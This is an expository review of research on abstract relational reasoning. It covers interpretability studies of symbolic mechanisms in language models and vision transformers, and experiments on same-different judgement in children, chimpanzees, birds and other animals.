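In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used both methods on Llama3-70B, an open language model from Meta. Each prompt contained two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and the first two items of a third. The items were random tokens (words or pieces of words) from the model's English vocabulary. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

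Suppose the prompt is "cup fox cup, tree pen tree, sock rain" and the correct next word is "sock". Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds it in three steps, each of which depends on a different group of attention heads:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, work on the last item of each complete example. At the second "cup", they attend to the first "cup", because the two match. They then pass on mainly the position of the matching word, not the word itself. The second "cup" thus receives a code that means "same as the first item", or role A. The second "tree" receives the same code.
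2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each complete example, where the role codes are. Both codes are A, so the heads predict that the next item will also have role A.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, attend to the item with role A in the unfinished example, which is "sock". They pass on the word itself, and the model outputs it.

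In the first step, the model has learned to do roughly what the Abstractor does by design.

To test whether the codes stand for roles or for words, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts like these:

| Rule | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup fox cup | tree pen tree | sock rain | sock |
| ABB | fox cup cup | pen tree tree | rain sock | sock |

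The last word of each complete example is the same in both prompts, and so is the answer. Only the roles differ. Patching the activity at those words from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt would change nothing if the activity encoded only the words. If it also encoded their roles, the model should treat the unfinished example as ABB and answer "rain".

The patches shifted the model towards "rain" at the expected places. In the early layers, the effect was mostly at the last word of each complete example, where the symbol abstraction heads work. In the middle layers, it was at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped only the last two words, so that the correct answer changed. That patch took effect in the later layers.

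Ablation gave similar results. As Yang and colleagues switched off more heads of any one of the three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the least relevant heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them before the probability fell to zero.

Earlier research described simpler induction heads, which find a previous occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it. The symbolic induction heads appear to be a different set, because heads' scores on the two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.13).

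The codes are not perfectly abstract. The symbol abstraction heads produced similar outputs whenever the role was the same, even if the words differed, but these outputs also kept some information about the words. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model carries out their three steps only approximately.

The patching and ablation experiments used only 20 prompts each. The model had answered all of the patching prompts correctly, so the patching results reveal little about the 5% it got wrong. The researchers later extended the analysis to 13 models from four families and found similar mechanisms in three of the families. All of these experiments used arbitrary words that the models had seen in training, so the results do not show that the models could do the same with a token they had never encountered, which is the case that Marcus's argument is about.

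### Two stages in vision transformers

With pictures, a network first has to work out what the objects look like. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied how pretrained vision transformers do this after further training on two tasks. In the same-different task, each picture had two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the network had to decide whether they matched in both shape and colour. In their version of relational match-to-sample, each picture had two pairs of objects, and the network had to decide whether both pairs showed the same relation.

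The CLIP-pretrained transformer worked in two stages. In the first half of its 12 layers, most attention heads compared parts of the same object with each other. From about the sixth layer, they mostly linked an object to things outside it. On relational match-to-sample, attention peaked first between the two objects of a pair and then between the pairs, which is the order in which a person might solve the problem.

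Attention patterns alone don't show what the network does with the information, so the researchers changed the network's internal codes and observed its answers. They found that the early layers kept shape and colour in separate parts of each object's code. If a picture had a red square and a blue square, for example, replacing the code for blue with the code for red from another picture made the network answer "same". These swaps worked in the early layers but not from the fifth layer on, presumably because the network had already used the information.

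For relational match-to-sample, the network must also represent the relation itself. Lepori and colleagues trained probes to read from each layer whether a pair was "same" or "different". They then added the direction that a probe associated with "different" to the network's activity for a "same" pair. At the fifth layer, this reliably made the network treat the pair as different, whatever the objects looked like. In later layers, the probes still read the relation correctly, but adding the direction no longer had this effect.

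The comparison was only partly abstract. The researchers replaced the colour or shape codes of both objects with new codes, either identical or different, and checked whether the network's answer matched the new codes. It often did when they made the new codes by adding two familiar ones, and less often when they blended two. It seldom did when they drew each value separately from the range found in familiar codes, and never when the codes were random. A dot product would have identified two identical random codes as a match. The transformer had learned a comparison that worked for objects similar to familiar ones, which may be one reason why such networks do worse on some unfamiliar kinds of picture.

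### Pretraining with and without captions

Lepori and colleagues also tested DINOv2, which pretrains a network on images without captions. The comparison helps to show whether CLIP's success depends on its captions. The CLIP and DINOv2 transformers both scored at least 97% on new pictures in both tasks. Both had the two stages, and the researchers could reverse either one's judgement about a pair by adding a "same" or "different" direction.

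A vision transformer can therefore learn either task without captions. This counts against a strong version of the language proposal, at least for networks. It does not rule out that captions help, because the two networks also differed in other ways.

Other pretraining without captions worked less well. The transformer pretrained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, did not go through the same sequence of stages on relational match-to-sample. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining data may matter more than the method, since earlier research found that transformers need a lot of data to learn to process nearby patches first. They did not test this by varying the amount of data while keeping the method fixed.

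To test what a transformer without pretraining lacks, they trained one to give the right answers and added one or both of two extra objectives. One rewarded it for keeping shape and colour in separate parts of its internal representation. The other rewarded it for attending first within objects, then between them. During training, each shape appeared in only a few colours. The table shows percentage accuracy on new pictures with familiar combinations of shape and colour, and on pictures with new combinations.

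| Extra training goal | Same-different, familiar combinations | Same-different, new combinations | Match-to-sample, familiar combinations | Match-to-sample, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 76.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6 | 86.1 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Attention in stages | 93.9 | 92.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Both | not reported | not reported | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Either goal alone greatly improved the same-different judgement, but relational match-to-sample required both. The architecture was the same in every row, but the designers had still supplied part of the solution by writing the steps into the training goals instead of the network. The distinction between the architecture proposal and the training proposal is therefore less sharp than it first appears.

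### Keeping each object's features together

The pictures in those experiments were simple, and each object fitted neatly into the transformer's image patches. In a more crowded scene, a network must also track which features belong together, a difficulty Greff and colleagues illustrated with apples and pears. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) investigated how seven vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, track this.

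In the main task, a model receives a picture and an incomplete description of it. For example, if the picture has an orange triangle and a purple triangle, and the description is "There is an orange triangle and a", the model has to add "purple triangle". Assouel and colleagues found that the models use internal codes, called position IDs, for where an object is, regardless of what it looks like. Three groups of attention heads handle these codes. When the model processes the words "orange triangle", ID retrieval heads find the position of that object in the picture. At the end of the prompt, ID selection heads select the position of the object still to be described. Feature retrieval heads then use that position to retrieve "purple" and "triangle" from the right part of the image.

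If this is right, changing only the position code should make a model describe the wrong object. To test this, the researchers made a second picture with the two triangles swapped, and patched the activity of the ID selection heads from one run into the other. As predicted, the patch pushed the model towards naming the orange triangle again.

They also tried realistic computer-generated scenes with two animals of different colours, subtracting the code for one side and adding the code for the other. With the best of the many intervention strengths and numbers of heads they tried, this worked more than 79% of the time for every group of heads in every model.

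The models used the same codes for different tasks. Assouel and colleagues measured the codes in the description task, then added them while the models answered questions such as which colour is directly above a given object. Accuracy improved in five models, and the other two were already close to perfect. A code that works in more than one task is better evidence of a general mechanism than one found in a single type of prompt.

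Faulty position codes also explain some of the models' mistakes. The codes are less distinct when many objects share colours and shapes. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, an earlier study of Qwen2-VL, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) replaced the weak codes with average codes from pictures whose objects had more distinct features. With nine objects, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, compared with 99% on the easier pictures. With sixteen, it rose from 59% to 70%, compared with 79%. Repairing the codes closed about half of the gap, so something else must account for the rest.

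The architecture of these models gives each image patch a code for its position, and attention lets a model use one piece of information to look up another, though the models were not designed to use position IDs. Assouel and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism comes from these features or from the training data. The question is hard to settle with large pretrained models, because nobody can easily change one factor and train them again.

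### Varying the data and the architecture

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, therefore trained smaller networks from scratch. Their standard network was a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and roughly 90 million weights. Each prompt had one complete example of ABA or ABB, followed by the first two items of a second example of the same pattern, all made from arbitrary tokens. For example, after "cup fox cup sock rain", the network should output "sock".

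The trained transformer had symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama3-70B, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. It kept the two candidate answers in separate parts of its internal representation. Over several layers, it then moved one or the other into the part that determines the output, depending on the rule.

To measure how far a network relied on an abstract role, Li and Webb used an intervention at the last item of the complete example. They averaged the network's activity there over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a code for role A, $e_A$, and over 1,000 ABB prompts to get a code for role B, $e_B$. The two sets of prompts used the same tokens, so the averages differed only because of the rule. For a new ABA prompt, they changed the activity $z$ at that position in every layer:

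$$z \leftarrow z - e_A + e_B$$

If the network now answers "rain" instead of "sock", the answer has flipped. The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the network gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. A high rate shows that the network uses the same role code for many tokens.

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways:

| What they varied | Least diverse training | Flip rate | Most diverse training | Flip rate |
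|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens restricted to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The last row is the most informative. If "fox" only ever fills role B in training, a network can infer from a final "fox" that the rule is ABB, without comparing it with any other item. Networks trained this way scored close to 100% on ordinary test prompts. When Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that "fox" filled role A, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed, even though each token had filled only one role in training, presumably because learning thousands of separate associations is harder than learning to compare.

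The other rows are harder to interpret. With 200 training examples, the networks memorised them and failed on new prompts, so the low flip rate shows little more than that they had not learned the task. Each prompt also has four different tokens, so 200 prompts can include at most 800 of the 10,000 in the vocabulary. Most tokens in the test prompts would have been new to the networks, which were therefore unlikely to output them. Unseen tokens can explain only part of the pattern, because 20,000 prompts would include nearly every token, but the flip rate did not reach 100% until there were 100,000 prompts.

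The vocabulary result may have a simple explanation. Fifty tokens allow only about 11 million different prompts, so the two million used in training covered nearly a fifth of them. With that much coverage, a rough statistical solution may be enough. With 10,000 tokens, two million prompts are a tiny share of the possibilities.

The comparison between two rules and ten also changed the length of the patterns. The two rules were ABA and ABB, while the ten were five-item patterns such as ABABA and AABBA. The longer patterns may themselves have led the networks to use role codes. Training on only two of the five-item patterns would show how much of the rise from 5% to 95% came from the number of rules.

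These flip rates also depend on how long a network has trained. Li and Webb measured them when a network first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the networks with small vocabularies, their flip rates eventually rose sharply too, so limited data had only delayed the role codes.

### Is the architecture irrelevant?

Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that might help it handle roles. In one version, each position had its own weights in the layers between the attention steps. In another, attention used the same learned transformation to look information up and to pass it on. Both had a flip rate of 100%, as did the standard transformer. A third version, which compared items with a small learned network instead of the dot product, had a flip rate of about 90% and varied more between runs. Finally, they trained a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, and its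 flip rate was 100% in all five runs.

The results were much the same in a second task, which required the network to link names to attributes. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the answer is "tall". The transformer and the multilayer perceptron both had flip rates of 100%. In the transformer, the rate fell to 44% when each token served only as a name or only as an attribute during training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had five tokens.

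Li and Webb conclude that these mechanisms arise mainly from the diversity of the data, not from the architecture. Their experiments show that this kind of role code does not require attention, which is strong evidence against the claim that a network must have a special component for comparison. However, they do not show that architecture makes no difference.

The experiment compared the architectures under generous conditions, with a vocabulary of 10,000 and a training set of five million prompts. Nearly every version reached the maximum flip rate, so the experiment could not reveal differences that might appear with less data. At 24 prompts per step, the transformer needed about 20,000 training steps (roughly half a million prompts) to reach its highest accuracy, and the multilayer perceptron needed about 40,000 (roughly a million prompts). The comparison does not test the main claim of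 the relational bottleneck's defenders, which is that it saves data.

One of Li and Webb's own results shows that network size can matter a great deal. With a vocabulary of 50, they compared the 12-layer transformer with a two-layer version with about half a million weights. When each first reached 95% accuracy, the large network had a flip rate of 0% and the small one 96%. The data were equally diverse, so the difference came from the networks. Li and Webb think the small network lacked the capacity for a statistical shortcut and had to learn the rule from the start. Al-Saeedi and Harma's *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* also reports that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template.

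All the networks, including the multilayer perceptron, also kept a shared embedding table. Li and Webb's result therefore does not contradict Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof, which covers only perceptrons without such a table.

The test prompts were new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary. By the time the transformer reached its highest accuracy in the architecture comparison, each token had appeared in nearly 200 training prompts on average. Even the test with reversed roles used familiar tokens, though in unfamiliar positions. The high flip rates therefore do not show that these networks would apply ABA to entirely new tokens, as the infants in Marcus's experiment were supposed to do with new sounds.

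Tong and Pehlevan's 2024 experiment comes closer to that test, because their multilayer perceptron had to handle symbols absent from training. They measured accuracy rather than role codes, but found a similar dependence on vocabulary. Together, the two studies support the training proposal that a plain network, given enough variety, can learn a comparison that works for new items whose embeddings resemble the old ones.

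How the perceptron does this is less clear. In the transformer, Li and Webb changed the activity at one position and traced the role code to particular heads. The perceptron mixes all positions together, so they had to change its whole internal state. The flips show that it has some code for the rule that does not depend on particular tokens, but Li and Webb leave open how it uses this code.

A low flip rate is also hard to interpret. It means that swapping two average codes rarely changed the answer as expected, but a network could still represent the same role in a more complicated way that the swap misses.

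### Whether the codes are symbols

Yang and colleagues see their findings as a possible resolution of the old dispute over symbols and neural networks. Llama3-70B had no built-in symbol system, which counts against the claim that such a system must be innate. But if the model succeeds by developing its own variables, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that it only implements the kind of system they had in mind. Which side the findings support more depends on whether the codes really are symbols.

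McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, offer the broadest evidence that networks have something like them. They tested whether a formula could replace the part of a network that encodes its input. In the formula, each item has a vector $f_i$ and each role, such as "subject" or "object", has a vector $r_i$. The code for the whole input is

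$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result. As a small example, let A be 1 and C be 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without the final transformation, the code for CA is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and the code for AC is (1, 3). Simply adding the letters would give 4 for both.

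McCoy and colleagues fitted such formulas to multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks, transformers and seven large language models. When they replaced a network's own encoding with the formula's output, the network's behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit a single role in the encoding. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the language model behaved as if the lawyer were clever. A formula fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject still worked on such sentences.

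The last result matters most for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity. It suggests that the networks combine a reusable code for the word with a reusable code for the role, rather than storing "scientist as subject" as a separate item. But the formula describes only how a network encodes its input. The network's later layers process that code, and they may not follow anything like a symbolic rule.

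Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, are more cautious about the word "symbol". They distinguish the problem that a mind or network solves from the steps it takes to solve it. Logic or grammar may best describe the problem even if nothing inside the system manipulates logical formulas. People's ability to combine ideas in new ways used to count as evidence that they think by operating on symbols. Griffiths and colleagues argue that it no longer does, because neural networks now behave similarly.

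This argument would be much weaker if the networks turned out to use symbols internally. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and expect the networks to fall somewhere between having a full symbol system and having no symbols. They also point out that the mechanisms researchers have found are often brittle. For example, one well-known set of attention heads identifies who received something in sentences such as "John gave a drink to", but it fails when the grammar changes slightly.

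The two positions are closer than they look. They differ mainly on how strict the definition should be, and some of the same people hold both. Taylor Webb worked on the Llama3-70B study, the experiments with networks trained from scratch, and the paper by Griffiths and colleagues, to which Thomas McCoy also contributed.

The role codes in Llama3-70B and the "same" and "different" directions in the vision transformers count as symbols if a symbol is a code that stays roughly the same when the items change and that determines the answer. The evidence doesn't show that they are variables in Marcus's sense, which must accept any value, because the role codes still contain traces of the words and the vision transformers could not compare random codes. In most of Li and Webb's experiments, the role code also only has to distinguish ABA from ABB, which a single switch could do without any of the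 larger structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed to thought.

People may not meet the strict standard either. Yang and colleagues note that people also handle the same logical problem better or worse depending on what it is about, and they suggest that the brain, too, may process symbols only approximately. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* treats this flexibility as a strength because it lets networks learn irregular patterns as well as regular ones.

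Even if these codes count as symbolic, the networks may not have acquired them the way a child would. Griffiths and colleagues point out that the networks with the most symbol-like behaviour learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are themselves symbolic systems. Networks trained on only as much language as a child hears, or on first-person video, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

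## Children and animals: does relational judgement need language or culture?

Language models learn everything through language, so studying them cannot show whether relational judgement depends on it. Studies of animals and infants are more useful. If an animal with no words can match one "same" pair to another, words are not necessary, at least for that species. If it fails at first but succeeds after learning a symbol for "same", the symbol may be what it lacked.

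### Chimpanzees with tokens

The language proposal draws heavily on work with Sarah, a chimpanzee whom the psychologist David Premack taught to communicate with plastic chips that worked like words, including one for "same" and one for "different". Gentner, Shao and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning same and different relations* that Sarah solved every relational match-to-sample problem Premack set. Four other chimpanzees, also raised by people but not taught symbols, still performed at chance after 15 sessions of 12 trials, even though the experimenters corrected their mistakes.

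In *The codes of man and beasts* (1983), Premack proposed two mental codes to explain the difference. An animal can keep track of where things are with something like mental images, but it needs a more abstract code to compare one relation with another. Premack thought language training could help a species use an abstract code it already had, but could not create one.

Sarah had learned to combine chips into sentence-like strings, so grammar, vocabulary or practice at communicating might have explained her success. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, tested her alongside chimpanzees that had learned to use tokens but had no language training. According to a later review, Thompson, Rattermann and Oden's *Perception and Judgment of Abstract Same-Different Relations by Monkeys, Apes and Children* (2001), three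 chimpanzees had learned to pick a heart-shaped token for two like objects and a token with a diagonal bar for two unlike ones, while a fifth animal had learned neither tokens nor language.

The tokens were out of sight during the relational match-to-sample test. The experimenters rewarded every choice, so the chimpanzees could not learn the answers from the rewards. The three that had learned the heart and bar tokens chose correctly on 91%, 84% and 81% of trials, and Sarah on 81%. The chimpanzee that had not learned any tokens scored 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

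Thompson and colleagues concluded that experience with tokens for abstract relations had made the difference, "not language per se". Their experiment does separate token experience from language, since three animals succeeded without anything like a grammar. But these animals learned to use the heart and the bar through many rewarded trials of telling "same" from "different", so having a symbol may have helped them, or the practice may have. Only one chimpanzee in the experiment had not had this training.

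Thompson and colleagues suggest that a token can help even when it is absent because the chimpanzee remembers it. Two apples would bring the heart to mind, as would two shoes, while a cup and a key would bring the bar to mind. The chimpanzee would then only have to match heart with heart, which is about as easy as matching an apple with an apple.

Tokens are not enough for every species. Macaque monkeys learned to choose a circle after an identical pair and a triangle after a non-identical pair, even with new pairs, but they still failed relational match-to-sample. Thompson, Rattermann and Oden think the monkeys never noticed the relation itself. In a looking test, macaques spent 60% of their time on a new object shown beside a familiar one, but 52% on a new relation shown beside a familiar one, which is no clear preference. This fits Premack's view that symbols help only a species that already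 has the abstract code.

### Teaching children words

Christie and Gentner (2014), in *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task*, tested the common assumption that young children would find relational match-to-sample easy. They showed each child a card with two identical shapes, such as two squares, and asked which of two other cards was more like it. One of these cards had another identical pair, such as two circles, and the other had two different shapes, such as a circle and a triangle. Each child did this eight times without correction.

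In a second experiment, children first had four practice trials with correction. In a third, they first helped a puppet learn the words "same" and "different" by naming pictures of pairs, but nobody used the words in the test. The fourth experiment had no training. The experimenter called the sample card a "truffet", a made-up word, and asked which of the other two was also a truffet. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

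| Condition | Two-year-olds | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 55 | 56 | 65 |
| Practice with correction | 50 | 56 | not tested |
| "Same" and "different" taught first | 53 | 69 | not tested |
| Sample called a "truffet" | 65 | 71 | 79 |

Without help, only the four-year-olds did reliably better than chance, and only slightly. Learning "same" and "different" helped the three-year-olds, especially those who picked up the words quickly. The quick learners scored 83% and the slower ones 57%. Learning the words did not help the two-year-olds, nearly half of whom had not mastered them after 24 pictures. The made-up word worked at every age.

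Christie and Gentner propose that the word "truffet", though meaningless to the children, helped them discover the relation by prompting them to compare the cards. Young children assume that two things with the same name are alike in some important way. On this account, a child asked to find another truffet compares the sample with each of the other cards, lining up their parts. Two squares and two circles have no shape in common, but lining them up helps the child notice that each pair is made of two matching shapes.

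Other experiments by Dedre Gentner and colleagues fit the same account. In one that Thompson, Rattermann and Oden describe, an experimenter hid a sticker under one of three toys of different sizes, and the child had to look under the toy of the same relative size in another set. The toy that looked most like the experimenter's was deliberately put in the wrong position. Three-year-olds found the sticker on 32% of trials with detailed toys and 54% with plain ones. When the experimenter called the toys "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby", the figures rose to 79% and 89%. In *Language as cognitive tool kit*, Gentner (2016) argues that relational concepts are hard to acquire and that language is one of the main ways children learn them.

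The evidence that words help children recognise relations has several weaknesses. Each group in the 2014 experiments had only 13 to 18 children, and the three-year-olds who had learned "same" and "different" did only marginally better than those who had not (p = 0.051). Made-up words also do not always help. Gentner and colleagues cite an experiment in which 18-month-olds learned to recognise one thing resting on another, whatever the objects were, if they heard the word "on", but not in silence or with an unfamiliar word.

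A more serious problem is that the sample card in the 2014 experiments always showed a "same" pair, so the correct answer was always the card with two identical shapes. A child who simply liked matching shapes would have scored 100% without looking at the sample. Kroupin and Carey (2021), in *Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample*, point out that children could therefore succeed without relational reasoning. They put success at about age five on the full task, which uses both "same" and "different" samples. Gentner and colleagues reply that four-year-olds passed the full task in unpublished work.

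Children may also improve without any new words. In Christie and Gentner's first experiment, the three-year-olds went from 42% correct on the first three trials to 69% on the last three. Thompson, Rattermann and Oden report early results from toddlers of 18 to 24 months. Half spent three days learning tokens for "same" and "different", while the others only played with the tokens and the pairs. Both groups rose above chance on relational match-to-sample and did not differ significantly, so seeing many pairs may have been enough.

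### Sameness without words

Infants seem to notice sameness long before they can speak. In experiments that Gentner and colleagues describe, seven-month-olds watched pairs of identical objects until they lost interest, usually after six to nine pairs. They then looked longer at a new "different" pair than at a new "same" pair. Infants who had watched "different" pairs looked longer at the new "same" pair. Three-month-olds showed some of the same ability. These results warrant some caution because they rely on looking time, as did the 1999 syllable experiment that larger studies failed to reproduce.

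Infant chimpanzees behave similarly. After playing with two identical toys, they spent longer handling a new pair if its toys differed from each other. The same animals failed relational match-to-sample despite extensive training. Gentner and colleagues attribute this gap to the different demands of the tests. In the looking and handling tests, the subject sees several examples of one relation in a row, and researchers measure whether a change attracts its attention. In relational match-to-sample, the subject has to recognise the relation in each new pair and act on it.

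Ducklings are a more surprising case. A newly hatched duckling will follow almost any moving object it sees at the right time, as it would normally follow its mother. In 2016 Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik showed day-old ducklings a pair of objects moving in a circle. The University of Oxford's *Bird-brained?* explains that a duckling that had seen two spheres later had to choose between a pair of pyramids and a pair made up of a cube and a cuboid. It should follow the pyramids if it had learned that the spheres were the same.

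According to the university's account, about three-quarters of the ducklings followed the pair with the familiar relation. Life Lines' *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* (2016) gives slightly lower figures, 32 of 47 ducklings that had learned with shapes and 45 of 66 that had learned with colours. The total, 77 of 113 or 68%, is still far more than chance would produce. The ducklings had received no reward and no training beyond watching the first pair. The test has the form of relational match-to-sample, with the first pair as a remembered sample.

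Honeybees can also learn to match stimuli. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to fly past a sample colour into a Y-shaped maze, where the arm with the same colour led to sugar water. The bees then applied the matching rule to black-and-white patterns they had never seen, and bees trained with smells applied it to colours.

Relational match-to-sample is much harder for most animals, though a few have learned it without words. Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson trained 29 baboons on a touchscreen, and six reached 80% correct after roughly 15,000 to 32,000 trials each. Kroupin and Carey note that most primates trained this way fall back to chance on new items, which suggests that they had memorised the answers to particular problems. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* therefore goes too far in presenting the baboon results as "an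 incontrovertible yes" to the question of whether animals can perceive analogies without language. Still, a few individuals did succeed with new items, at a somewhat lower rate, and memory cannot explain that.

Crows and parrots learned faster. *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning* (Kroupin and Carey, 2022) describes experiments from 2015 in which Anna Smirnova, Tanya Obozova and colleagues trained two crows and two parrots. The birds first learned to match cards by colour, shape and number. They then did relational problems in sets of four. In three of the four, the correct card matched the sample in both its objects and its relation (AA goes with AA, not BC), and the birds got a reward only for correct answers. The fourth was a test problem in which the correct card matched the sample only in its relation (DD goes with EE, not FG), and the birds got a reward whatever they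 chose. From the first session, the crows were right on 83% of the test problems and the parrots on 72%, about as often as on the easier ones.

The birds succeeded without language, which shows that language is not necessary for relational matching in these species. However, their training drew attention to relations, so their success does not show that they would have matched relations untrained, as nearly all human adults do.

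### Matching and variety

Several of these results have simpler explanations. To choose the arm with the same colour, a bee can remember the sample and fly towards whatever resembles it. Kroupin and Carey write this procedure as "store x, seek x". It works for any *x*, so the bee will handle new patterns correctly without having to classify a pair as "same". In relational match-to-sample, the subject has to store the relation itself, so researchers treat it as the better test of whether an animal has a concept of sameness.

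A different simple explanation applies to experiments with large displays. Pigeons and macaques that fail with pairs often succeed if each display has 16 icons, either all identical or all different. Edward Wasserman and colleagues found that the animals were responding to how varied a display was, which researchers measure as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the icons of kind $i$. If all 16 icons are identical, the one kind has a share of 1, and since $\log_2 1 = 0$, the entropy is 0 bits. If all 16 are different, each has a share of 1/16. The base-2 logarithm of 1/16 is −4, so each kind contributes 4/16, and the total is 4 bits. In a set of two different icons, each has a share of 1/2, so the entropy is only 1 bit.

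| Display | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 2 identical icons | 0 |
| 16 identical icons | 0 |
| 15 identical icons and 1 odd one | 0.34 |
| 2 different icons | 1 |
| 8 icons of one kind and 8 of another | 1 |
| 16 different icons | 4 |

An array of 16 identical icons has 0 bits of entropy, and an array of 16 different icons has 4. With only two icons the values are 0 and 1, which are harder to tell apart if the animal has only a rough sense of variety. A concept of sameness would not depend on the number of icons in this way.

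Mixed displays can show whether someone is judging sameness or variety. Someone who asks whether all the icons are the same will put a display with one odd icon among the "different" ones, whereas someone judging by variety will put it close to the identical ones, because its entropy is only 0.34 bits. Jean-Rémy Hochmann and colleagues found in 2017 that three-year-olds matched large displays by variety, as many animals do. Some four-year-olds, like adults, drew a sharp line between "all the same" and everything else. These children explained their choices with the words "same" and "different" more often than other four-year-olds did, and more of them passed relational match-to-sample afterwards. In the same research, 88% of the mostly five-year-old children who passed that task used the words or an equivalent phrase, and none of those who failed did. The words and the ability therefore tend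 to appear together, but that doesn't show which comes first.

The duckling experiment used only pairs, so its results are consistent with the ducklings having learned either the relation between the items or how varied the items were (their entropy). A pair has an entropy of 0 exactly when its two items are the same, so a duckling that had learned either one from its first pair would make the same choice.

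### A difference of kind or of experience

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that the gap between people and other animals is a difference in kind. They accept that animals perceive similarities and compare things, but they think animals cannot form a representation of "same" that is independent of particular stimuli and can be used in further reasoning, such as comparing one relation with another. A bee that matches colours is compatible with this view, and a day-old duckling may be too. But if the three are right, no amount of training should teach an animal real relational matching, because it cannot represent the relation in the required form.

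Gentner and Christie (2008), replying to them, agreed that relational ability is central to human intelligence but gave language and other symbol systems a larger role. They think people are born with a considerable relational capacity, which a symbol system then greatly extends. The token-trained chimpanzees fit this view better than the idea of an absolute gap. So do the crows and parrots, although they had help from training rather than from symbols.

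Kroupin and Carey also deny that these species have a limited capacity, but they doubt that success always requires a new concept. A subject may already have the concept of sameness but not think to use it. Any two cards are alike in many ways, and the subject has to guess which similarity the experimenter has in mind. A child who expects shape or colour to count will look for a matching shape or colour, find none and pick a card more or less at random.

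Adults can fail a test of sameness even though nobody doubts that they understand it. In an online study by Kroupin and Carey, 601 American adults chose correctly on 96% of relational match-to-sample trials without feedback. But in a 2013 study by Leyre Castro and Wasserman, 52% of college students failed to learn a simpler task, pressing one button for "same" pairs and another for "different" ones. After 48 trials with feedback, these students had still not reached 70% correct in a block of twelve. Some of them had come up with elaborate theories about what the pictures meant.

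Kroupin and Carey then tried to change what people look for without teaching them anything about relations. They gave adults a choice between a card with the same relation as the sample and a card that shared one of its objects. The adults chose the relation about half the time. They chose it more often after eight trials of matching single cards by number or by size, but not after eight trials of matching by colour or by overall identity. Even trials with no consistent right answer had this effect, provided that a partial match in shape or colour was always wrong. People had apparently learned to stop relying on shape and colour, and turned to the relation next.

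The same training worked with four-year-olds. Without training, they did no better than chance on the full relational match-to-sample task. After eight trials of matching by number or size, they scored above chance, with no feedback during the test. The training trials contained no relational matches, and Kroupin and Carey argue that so little practice could not have created a concept of sameness, so the children must already have had one.

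This is good evidence that failure at relational matching can come from what a subject looks for. It does not show that the children match adults, because scoring above chance is still far below 96%. It also does not explain every animal's failure. In one study, macaques mastered the same-different task but failed relational match-to-sample after more than 10,000 trials, which gave them ample opportunity to discard other ideas about the task. Kroupin and Carey think limits on capacity, missing concepts and different expectations each explain some failures.

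It also changes how to interpret the experiments with words. Teaching a three-year-old the word "same" may supply a concept, or it may only show the child what to attend to. "Truffet" may likewise only prompt the child to look for something other than shape, since the two cards with that name share no shape. Either effect would raise the child's score.

### Children in China and the United States

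If expectations matter this much, children who grow up with different ones should perform differently. In *Context shapes early diversity in abstract thought* (2019), Alexandra Carstensen and colleagues compared children in the United States and China. In their task, a child watches an experimenter put pairs of blocks on a toy that plays music. The toy might play for every "same" pair but not for any "different" pair. The child then chooses which of two new pairs will make it play.

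In earlier research, American toddlers under about two and a half did well on this task, but American three-year-olds did badly. This decline is odd if children acquire a concept gradually. The Chinese three-year-olds succeeded, and the scores of younger Chinese children showed no such dip. Carstensen and colleagues then gave three-year-olds in both countries evidence that fitted two explanations, one about a particular object and one about the relation. The American children tended to choose the explanation about the object, and the Chinese children tended to choose the one about the relation.

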